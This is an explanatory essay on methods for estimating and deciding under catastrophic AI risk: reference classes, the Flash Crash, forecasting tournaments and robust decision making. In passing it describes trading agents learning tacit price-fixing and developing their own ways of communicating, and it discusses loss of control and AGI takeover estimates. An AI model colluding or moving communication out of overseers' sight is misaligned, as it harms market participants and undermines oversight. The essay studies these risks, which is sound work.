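### What the models leave out

Jackson and colleagues' paper, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It mainly covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and some ways of losing control of AI.

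The workshop suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a small part of what could happen. If nine scenarios account for $2 billion in expected damage a year, the total for all cyberattacks must be at least $2 billion. A regulator could use this to show that expected damage exceeds a $1 billion limit, but not that it stays below a $5 billion limit. Safety decisions usually require showing that risk is below a limit.

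Even the lower bound holds only if the nine estimates aren't too high and don't count the same damage twice. The estimates could easily be too high, because Murray and colleagues keep companies' defences fixed while the attackers' AI improves. The researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which would limit this error but not remove it. Leaving out scenarios lowers the total while leaving out better defences raises it, so an analyst who doesn't know which effect is larger can't treat the result as a bound in either direction.

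Most current models represent one likely attack against one assumed defence at a single point in time. But an attack may last for weeks, with each side reacting to the other, and common tactics change from month to month. Modellers could add these reactions to the network, use an agent-based simulation, or keep the model simple and replace it often. Workshop participants generally agreed that a major change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule wasn't enough. They also worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

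An insurer can check a flood model against decades of flood records, but nobody can check these models' predictions of AI catastrophe that way, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could give some novices access to an AI system, leave others without it, and compare how many complete a harmless version of one step in the scenario. If the model predicted a large difference and the experiment finds none, that part of the model is wrong.

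Data on ordinary crime can also test these models. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. Failing to find it would be stronger evidence against the model than finding it would be in the model's favour, since many other things change while AI improves, and attackers who don't use AI will become hard to find as a comparison group.

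These tests are worth doing, but they mostly check common steps and losses. As with simulated markets, a model that predicts small failures well can still be wrong about how a large one would develop.

### When the interaction is the hazard

All of these cyberattack scenarios have an attacker, a target and a series of steps between them, which makes them close to problems of simplicity. Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for other risks with this structure, but they don't claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market.

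Interacting AI systems may cause harm without an attacker or an initial fault. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) explore such cases in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, with one scenario about an electricity grid run by AI agents and another about social welfare. In the grid scenario, trading agents may follow one another and make prices unstable, learn to keep prices high without any agreement, or produce chaotic prices because they use different strategies. They may also develop their own ways of communicating. In the welfare scenario, a social scoring system emerges although nobody set out to build one.

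Darius and colleagues wanted to identify and classify these risks, and did not assign probabilities to their scenarios. The scenarios can still change what engineers look for. For example, an engineer who tests each trading agent separately for faults would miss price-fixing that arises only when several agents learn in the same market.

A simple case shows why it is difficult to attach probabilities to scenarios. Suppose 1,000 household batteries each have an AI agent that decides when to charge, and each has a 1 per cent chance of starting to charge in any minute. If the agents are independent, about 10 batteries will start in a typical minute, and rarely more than 20. If the agents all respond to the same fall in the electricity price, all 1,000 may start at once. An event tree could include a branch for more than 500 starting together, but testing one battery wouldn't give the probability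 of that branch, because it depends on how the agents affect one another through the price.

One solution is to estimate the probability for that branch by simulation and the rest from ordinary records. Suppose misleading price signals occur four times a year, 5 per cent of them make most of the batteries charge together in simulation, and the grid's protective switches fail 1 per cent of the time. The expected number of blackouts is 4 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years.

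This calculation gives a real estimate if the branches are separate enough. But the 1 per cent failure rate may come from tests under normal loads, and a sudden surge from 1,000 batteries may make the switches fail more often. If they fail 20 per cent of the time in a surge, the estimate becomes one blackout every 25 years. The engineer therefore has to test the switches under the load that the simulated agents produce. If a blackout changes how the agents trade, the simulation has to include the switches too, and the event tree no longer separates the problem into parts.

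### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign the Code must use methods that are at least "state of the art" to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm.

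The Code allows a developer to give the estimate as a probability distribution or as a qualitative rating such as "moderate" or "critical". Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define the state of the art, and they found no consensus on what it was as of September 2026. The Act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2025, and its original timetable allowed the Commission to start imposing fines for breaches in August 2026. Developers therefore have a legal duty to use the best available methods while researchers still disagree about which methods those are.

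The Code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Failures that arise between different companies' AI systems are not a separate item. A single developer would also struggle to estimate the probability of such failures, because it usually can't test other companies' agents.

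## Can past cases and forecasters' judgement supply the number?

A developer that can't test other companies' agents can still look up how often similar systems have failed. Car insurers do this with drivers, without needing to explain each accident. This makes the method attractive for organized systems, whose mechanisms are hard to model. But somebody has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count.

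### One man, three probabilities

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of those attending were boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he got in without paying is 99 per cent if we treat him as a typical attendee, 33 per cent if we treat him as a Canadian, and 10 per cent if we treat him as a scout. The most specific class, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred, so it has no record to consult. (With exactly these counts, Alfred must have paid, because 9 scouts and 2 Canadians make 11 payers unless one person is both. With 11 payers instead of 10, the puzzle works.)

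This is the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert adapt their definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. In his view, every probability is relative to a condition, so all three figures for Alfred can be correct answers to different questions. He conceded that this doesn't tell anyone which figure to act on.

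Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and they disagree about 1,000 of them. One model gives these patients an average chance of 20 per cent and the other gives 40 per cent. The 1,000 patients form a reference class, so the hospital can count how many return. If 390 do, the first model is wrong about this group, and its designers can correct it.

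The operator of a large network of AI agents could use the same method to choose between two models of small faults. The method doesn't work for a single event. One analyst might give a market collapse next year a 1 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, but they have no group of 1,000 collapses to count.

### Cleverer species, past inventions and car recalls

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the fullest attempt to find reference classes for advanced AI. It draws on past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would outperform people at nearly everything. These are some of its estimates of the chance of extinction, or of the nearest equivalent in each class, over fifty years.

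| Reference class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Species that meet a cleverer one | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61 to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

The arithmetic means for the first two classes differ by a factor of more than 1,200. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in various ways and gets probabilities of human extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

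The estimate also depends on choices made within a class. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50 per cent chance of extinction for a species that meets a cleverer one. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven haven't driven anything to extinction. The average for a great ape is therefore 50 divided by 8, or 6.25 per cent. For the roughly 450 species of primate, it is 0.11 per cent. All three figures come from the same extinctions and differ only in which species the analyst compares with AGI.

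The estimate also depends on how the figures are averaged. In the species class, the arithmetic mean is almost 13 times the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean from odds. For the three figures above, the odds are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and about 1 to 900. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives odds of about 1 to 24, or a probability of 4 per cent. The arithmetic mean of the three figures is about 19 per cent.

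The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for this problem because the analyst is unsure which of the three classes is right. If each has an equal chance of being right, the overall risk is one third of each class's estimate, added together. This gives a higher risk than the geometric mean, which forecasters often use to combine several people's estimates because a single high guess affects it less.

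The class of past inventions has a different weakness, because no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff handles this with a standard formula, which estimates the chance that the next invention will cause extinction as 1/(2n + 2) after n inventions that did not. He gets about 5 per cent by counting nine broad categories of threatening invention, and 0.6 per cent by counting about 81 inventions separately. The formula would give 50 per cent with no past inventions, so much of the answer comes from the starting assumption.

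The same record can give an upper bound on the risk. If every category of invention had carried a 40 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all nine would have been only 1 per cent. Counting the 81 inventions separately lowers the bound to 5.5 per cent per invention. Both bounds assume that inventions are alike and independent. They also assume that the record would include failures, but nobody would be left to record an invention that had killed everyone. Ecologists who studied only collapsed populations had the opposite problem, because their sample left out the populations that survived.

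Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers one class with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which one a high or low figure depends on. Someone who thinks extinction is likely, for instance, has to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals. He offers his figures as starting points to adjust, and for that purpose his reply is fair. But it only explains why people disagree, and a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 leaves nearly all of the disagreement unresolved.

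### The Flash Crash

Automated markets resemble interacting AI systems more closely, because trading programs react to one another through prices. The best-documented failure of these markets is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines records of every regular trade that day in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It also quotes the official account by two US regulators.

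At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell the equivalent of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 2,700 in the next, and twice as many if volume doubled.

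High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the futures contracts at first. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs also sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the futures fell by about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44.

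High-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised trading volume, and therefore the selling program's target, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because the drop had triggered small investors' standing orders to sell. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 share trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started.

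Kirilenko and colleagues compared that day with the three days before it. The high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had before it, so a regulator watching them for unusual behaviour would have had no warning. Together, the short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, but the fund was trying to sell 75,000. This suggests that a sale becomes dangerous when it is much larger than the amount intermediaries are willing to hold, but it doesn't give the probability that someone will attempt one.

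Researchers still disagree about the cause. The data company Nanex argues that the fund's program never placed orders that could be filled immediately, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study which found that half of its orders could be. If experts can't agree on the mechanism of such a well-recorded crash, they will also disagree about which other events belong in the same class.

### Counting smaller crashes

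Much smaller crashes are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. The crashes lasted less than 0.65 seconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 extreme events in 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014, and 1,461 in 2021. In each event, a price moved by more than 0.8 per cent in one direction, over more than ten trades and in less than 1.5 seconds.

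These counts are very uneven, which makes them hard to use as a base rate. On 28 January 2021 there were 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines shares. Investors who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back, which pushed prices up. The average for 2021 was about six events a day, and if the events were independent, a day with 492 would practically never happen. Without that day, the total for 2021 falls to 969, still 84 per cent more than in 2014.

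An analyst who used the 2014 rate to forecast the 2021 rate would have underestimated it by almost a factor of three. Nineteen of the 100 shares differed between the two years, which may explain part of the increase.

These events also may not be failures of interacting machines. The 2012 study attributes them to a new phase of trading in which machines respond to one another faster than people can intervene. Henrichs and colleagues found that buyers' and sellers' prices moved apart just before the events. They think the usual cause is a brief shortage of orders, and that it doesn't matter whether programs or people cancel the orders. If they are right, we can learn less about AI agents from the record than its size suggests.

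Large crashes raise the opposite problem, because there are so few of them. Someone who counts only American stock market crashes as large as the one in 2010 may find just that one, but including currencies can add the pound in 2016 and the yen in 2019. It is harder to decide whether to count the Swiss franc's jump in 2015, since it began when Switzerland's central bank stopped holding the currency down. These choices can triple or quadruple the base rate.

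The traders are changing as well. According to Wang and Saxena, the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026. In their simulated market, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Some past cases may still be relevant. In 2000, a fake press release cut $2.2 billion from the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes, and all three language models that Wang and Saxena tested sold everything when they read it. Past cases are therefore probably a better guide to what sets off a crash than to how deep it will be.

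### What incident databases record

AI incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, so they may be the most direct source of a base rate. The earliest cases in one of them, the AI Incident Database, date from 1982. Freitas-Groff found that it contains at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people, and fewer than ten by most reasonable counts.

He extrapolated from these to an event that kills eight billion people, but warned that the data could not support doing so. The results support his warning. His geometric mean for this class is 0.139 per cent over fifty years, which cannot be correct because it is higher than the largest of the estimates, 0.104 per cent.

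Even a database that recorded many more deaths would leave out the systems that never caused harm. To get a rate, Freitas-Groff tried dividing by the number of AI companies, patents and journal articles, none of which measures how much people use AI. A rise in reports could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

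Such databases are also poorly suited to failures that arise from interactions between systems. In the Flash Crash, the selling program followed its owner's instructions and the high-frequency traders behaved as they had all week, so it is harder to identify which system to report than when a robot injures a worker. Near misses are even harder to record, since a spiral of selling that stops after two seconds may give nobody a reason to report it.

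### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no method can currently justify a probability of human extinction from AI. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared on the site now called AI as Normal Technology. They start from the political principle that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. They therefore think a forecaster's number needs a justification that a sceptic could accept. They consider three kinds of justification.

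Induction estimates a risk from a reference class of similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect, and that extinction from AI differs from more familiar risks only in degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on the class chosen, which an insurer can tolerate. But Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is too unlike any past event for induction to work at all.

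Deduction means estimating a risk from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid impacts as a case where this works, in combination with induction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a very large asteroid will hit. Physics then gives the size of asteroid that would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern it.

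The asteroid method can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because a large asteroid does what a small one does, with more energy. Nobody can extrapolate in the same way from small market crashes to large ones without knowing whether the same mechanism causes both. A one-second crash needs only a gap in the orders for one share, but the Flash Crash spread because arbitrageurs linked two markets.

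That leaves subjective probability, where a forecaster gives a number based on judgement. People trust such numbers when the forecaster has a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record isn't enough to tell whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, one of whom always knows and reports the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so she would give 1 per cent to a one-in-a-million risk.

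The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that with this score it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

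These numbers are so large mainly because of how they set up the comparison. Their forecasters predict different events, so most of the difference in their scores depends on whose events were easier. If both predict the same events, most of that luck cancels out. The only events that then separate them are those with a true probability below 1 per cent. On these, the better forecaster gains an average of about 0.0025 points per event, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The number of such events needed is roughly

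(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

The 1.645 is the usual multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. If only one event in a hundred is this rare, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume, the total is about 110,000 forecasts, roughly a thousandth of their figure.

The exaggeration is even easier to detect when the true risks are tiny. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance and none of them happens, that is enough to cast doubt on the forecasts, just as 300 test runs without a failure cast doubt on a 1 per cent failure rate. A forecasting site could run such a test.

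But their wider objection still holds after the correction, because the reference class problem also applies to forecasters. The test would measure how well someone forecasts 300 other rare events, such as earthquakes or coups, and we would have to assume that the skill carries over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published numbers are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They mention that forecasters could also underestimate the risk, but set this aside because they think the people who want restrictions should carry the burden of proof. A commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

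### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may take "negligible" to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion.

In Hickman's main example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10 per cent. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, and the second would raise his to 10.2 per cent. His estimate barely changes because he already gave such an attack an 80 per cent chance, while she gave it 1 per cent.

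The first person's numbers contradict one another, although Hickman doesn't mention it. A 1 per cent chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, puts the overall chance of extinction at one in 100,000 or more, but her overall estimate is ten times lower. This is a good argument for Hickman's side, because nobody could have found the contradiction if she had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would make her "more concerned".

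Hickman adds that published probabilities let others see who has been right. In December 2021, newspapers were printing confident but conflicting articles about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34 per cent in mid-December, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

The example supports her claim about accountability, but only for questions that events soon settle. Nobody could confirm a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy. The two sides therefore disagree less about forecasting than about whether a number is useful if it only records what someone believes. Such a number helps in comparing people's reasoning and catching contradictions, though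 neither use makes it accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest organised attempt to obtain such numbers took place between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or disease, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They made forecasts, argued with one another, and could earn money for persuading others.

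The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. There was as much disagreement within the groups as between them. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the high end of the experts' range was at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'.

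The arguments changed few minds. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from broad differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Sharing more information is therefore unlikely on its own to narrow the range of estimates, and their average would depend mostly on whom the organisers invited.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall, so their track records so far do not help us choose between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

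Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated progress most. A post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives the probabilities that specialists had assigned to the results on these three tests as 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. None of these is a terrible forecast by itself, and the three errors aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all three scores.

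Someone who underestimated AI progress didn't necessarily underestimate the risk, since faster progress could also bring better safeguards. But a superforecaster whose low risk estimate depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

### Panels since 2025

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a year's forecasts with the results. The median forecast was about right on two difficult tests, one of AI research and one of mathematics, and fairly close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that Murray and colleagues used in their cyberattack models. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others had wrongly expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. Better knowledge of the technology would have corrected only the first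 mistake.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates of biological risk from 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. They thought that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Such a ratio can be useful even when people disagree about the original risk, because someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 1 per cent can both accept that it has tripled. However, AI had already reached one critical threshold in early 2025 that most of the experts had not expected it to reach before 2030.

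The institute's largest current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run monthly through 2028. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

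About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). An expert who spread the 60 per cent evenly over the 15 years to 2040 would have given the first year only about 4 per cent. One such surprise proves little about a whole panel. But the error is in the same direction as those in the 2022 tournament, the biosecurity study and the Cybench forecasts, and adding experts doesn't average out errors that keep going in one direction.

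Murphy and colleagues also found that about half the variance in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The total variance is therefore about twice that of a typical expert, and a range that covered both sources would have to be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. A policymaker who consults only one adviser will see a range that is too narrow, even if the adviser is honest.

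*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes how the panel in June 2026 repeated a question from its first survey for the first time. Repeated questions show how much forecasters change their minds as evidence arrives, years before anyone knows whether they were right.

Forecasters could apply the same method to interacting AI systems if the questions were small enough. For example, a panel could predict how many one-second crashes Henrichs and colleagues' 100 shares will have next year, and how many of those crashes will fall on the worst day. Two groups that disagreed would know within a year which was closer, and after several years the more accurate group would have earned some trust. Trusting its probability for a collapse of the whole market would still require the untested assumption that people who can predict one-second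 crashes also understand one that lasts all afternoon.

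## How can one decide when no probability can be defended?

Regulators have to decide how AI agents may interact, even if no one can give them a trustworthy probability of a collapse. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) points out that people planning under deep uncertainty often have conflicting aims as well. The best-known method for such cases is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims to "yield better decisions" rather than better predictions.

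The idea goes back to an argument at RAND in 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands. The British fleet needed about two months to get there, and colleagues who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the Falklands War before it began. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics asked what use that insight was. Years later, Lempert answered that they should have asked whether the simulations could help Britain choose which forces to send.

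### How the method works

In ordinary decision analysis, people first agree on probabilities and then rank the policies. Robust decision making starts with the policies.

1. List the policies, the goals, the conditions nobody can predict, and one or more models that connect them.
2. Run every policy through many plausible futures. Each future is a full set of values for the unpredictable conditions, and analysts choose futures for their variety, not their likelihood.
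3. Find where each policy fails. Software searches the results for a simple description of the failures, such as "more than 3 per cent of agents are harmful and most agents run on one model".
4. Compare what each policy gains in some futures with what it loses in others.
5. Repair the most promising policies and run them again.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle that continues until the decision-makers settle on a robust policy, which does tolerably well compared with the alternatives in most of the futures considered but may not be the best in any of them. A bank stress test also avoids probabilities, but regulators choose its few scenarios in advance. In RAND's method, analysts search thousands of futures for the ones that cause trouble.

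### Three policies and four futures

Suppose a regulator is considering three policies. An open network lets AI agents from different companies deal with one another freely. A capped network lets each agent deal with only a few others. The third policy forbids any contact between different companies' agents. The table gives invented figures for each policy's net benefit, in millions of dollars a year.

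| Policy | Errors are independent | Agents share errors | Falsehoods spread | Both problems at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | 100 | 80 | 60 | −120 |
| Capped network | 60 | 45 | 45 | −40 |
| No contact | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Three traditional rules choose three different policies. One treats all the futures as equally likely and picks the policy with the highest average result. The worst-case rule, proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the policy whose worst result is least bad. Leonard Savage's rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a policy's result in a future and the best result any policy gives in that future. For example, when both problems occur, the capped network loses 40 and the best policy, the ban on contact, gains 10, so the capped network's regret is 50.

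| Policy | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | **30** | −120 | 130 |
| Capped network | 27.5 | −40 | **50** |
| No contact | 17.5 | **10** | 80 |

Each rule has a known weakness. The equal-probability rule depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. If the analyst splits the last column into an accident and an attack, with the same results for both, there are five futures instead of four. The open network's average then drops to 0, and the ban on contact has the highest average, 16. Under the worst-case rule, the analyst would choose the ban even if an open network earned $10 billion in each of the first three futures. The choice under the regret rule can change when someone adds a policy that nobody would choose. Adding a policy that earned nothing in the first three futures and 50 in the last would raise the capped network's largest regret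 to 90, so the analyst would choose the ban on contact, whose largest regret is 80.

Robust decision making usually counts the futures in which a policy performs tolerably. If a regret of up to 50 is tolerable, the capped network passes in all four futures, the open network in three and the ban in two. If the limit is 30, the open network still passes in three, but the other two policies pass in only one each. The regulator has to defend the limit much as a forecaster has to defend a probability, although the limit is about what people are willing to accept rather than what will happen.

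Improving a policy may matter more than choosing between rules. The capped network does worst when both problems occur, so the regulator could add an automatic halt. Suppose the halt reduces the loss in that future from 40 to 10 but lowers the result by 5 in each of the others. The results become 55, 40, 40 and −10. This policy has the highest average (31.25) and the smallest maximum regret (45), so the average and regret rules, which disagreed before, now both select it. Only the worst-case rule still selects the ban.

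### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and 4.5 million acres of farmland in the United States. In 2010, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began studying whether the river could meet its users' needs until 2060. Planners normally rely on past flows, but the climate is changing and projections of future flow vary widely. The Bureau therefore used robust decision making. It combined many possible patterns of flow with six levels of demand and two sets of operating rules to produce 23,508 futures, then simulated the dams and reservoirs month by month in each.

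Under existing management, the lower states risked running short when the river's long-term flow averaged below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions.

The Bureau then tested four packages of measures, such as desalination, reuse of waste water and conservation. A simulated manager checked two reservoirs and the previous five years of flow, and added the next measure whenever these fell below set levels. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead, one of the main reservoirs, cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured the environment cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. No package was enough in every future. The states went ahead with the options with the least regret,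 and later work by Bloom suggested that they would need more drastic steps, such as water markets, if the chance of a severe decline reached about 30 per cent.

By 2022, the drought had become longer and more severe than people expected, so the planners were right to take dry futures seriously. This doesn't show that they chose better measures than they would have with ordinary planning.

The Bureau also had a detailed model of reservoirs whose operating rules are known, while regulators of AI agents have no comparable model. The method doesn't need probabilities, but it still needs a result for every policy in every future. If nobody knows what a cap on connections would do, the figures in the capped network's row are guesses. Analysts can treat each possible mechanism as another set of futures and run them all, but only for mechanisms someone has thought of.

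### Does every choice imply a probability?

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, object that these rules only hide the probabilities. Let p be the chance that both problems occur at once, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. The expected results are

- open network: 80 − 200p
- capped network with a halt: 45 − 55p
- no contact: 20 − 10p

The open network is best if p is below about 24 per cent, the ban on contact is best above about 56 per cent, and the capped network with a halt is best in between. A regulator who chooses the capped network is therefore acting as if p were in that middle range. Bayesians think the regulator should state that belief so that others can criticise it. Although Savage proposed the regret rule, he also proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had probabilities.

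The objection is correct, but it is easier to meet than it seems. The regulator only needs to know whether p is between 24 and 56 per cent. Bloom's 30 per cent is the equivalent threshold for the Colorado. The halt also makes the judgement easier, because without it the capped network would be best only between 27 and 37.5 per cent.

Defenders of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley developed at length in 1991, reply that a belief can be a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports only a range of 10 to 40 per cent for p. The capped network with a halt then has an expected result between 23 and 39.5, and the ban on contact between 16 and 19. The regulator can reject the ban, because the capped network is better at every value of p in the range. The open network's expected result is between 0 and 60, so the range doesn't settle whether it is better than the capped network.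 A cautious regulator might choose the policy with the highest minimum expected result, which is the capped network.

Using a range also has a drawback, because it can lead someone to turn down a sure gain. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if both problems occur. Someone with this range might refuse to buy it for 20 cents, because p could be 10 per cent, and refuse to sell an identical one for 30 cents, because p could be 40 per cent. Accepting both offers would have earned 10 cents whatever happened. A range still seems more honest than a single average when experts differ by a factor of ten. It also lets readers see when the disagreement doesn't matter, which an average would hide.

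Leaving the network open is the best of the three policies only if p is below 24 per cent, and a ban is best only if p is above 56 per cent. Someone who says that p is unknowable has given no reason to believe either, so the lack of a reliable probability can't justify a ban, nor can it justify leaving AI alone, as some people conclude. Doing nothing needs a separate argument, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that governments owe people a justification for restricting them. So does acting early, perhaps that companies would find it hard to disconnect their agents once they depended on them.

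### When models agree on a ranking

Analysts who disagree about the size of a risk can still compare safeguards. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a market collapse at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. Both estimate that a cap on connections would remove three quarters of the risk, and that making companies use different AI models would remove one third. If the two safeguards cost the same and the regulator can afford only one, it should choose the cap whichever analyst is right about the chance of a collapse.

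The ranking doesn't show whether the cap is worth buying. If a collapse would cost $10 billion, the cap prevents $7.5 million of expected damage a year under one model and $750 million under the other. At a price of $100 million a year, it is worth buying only under the second model.

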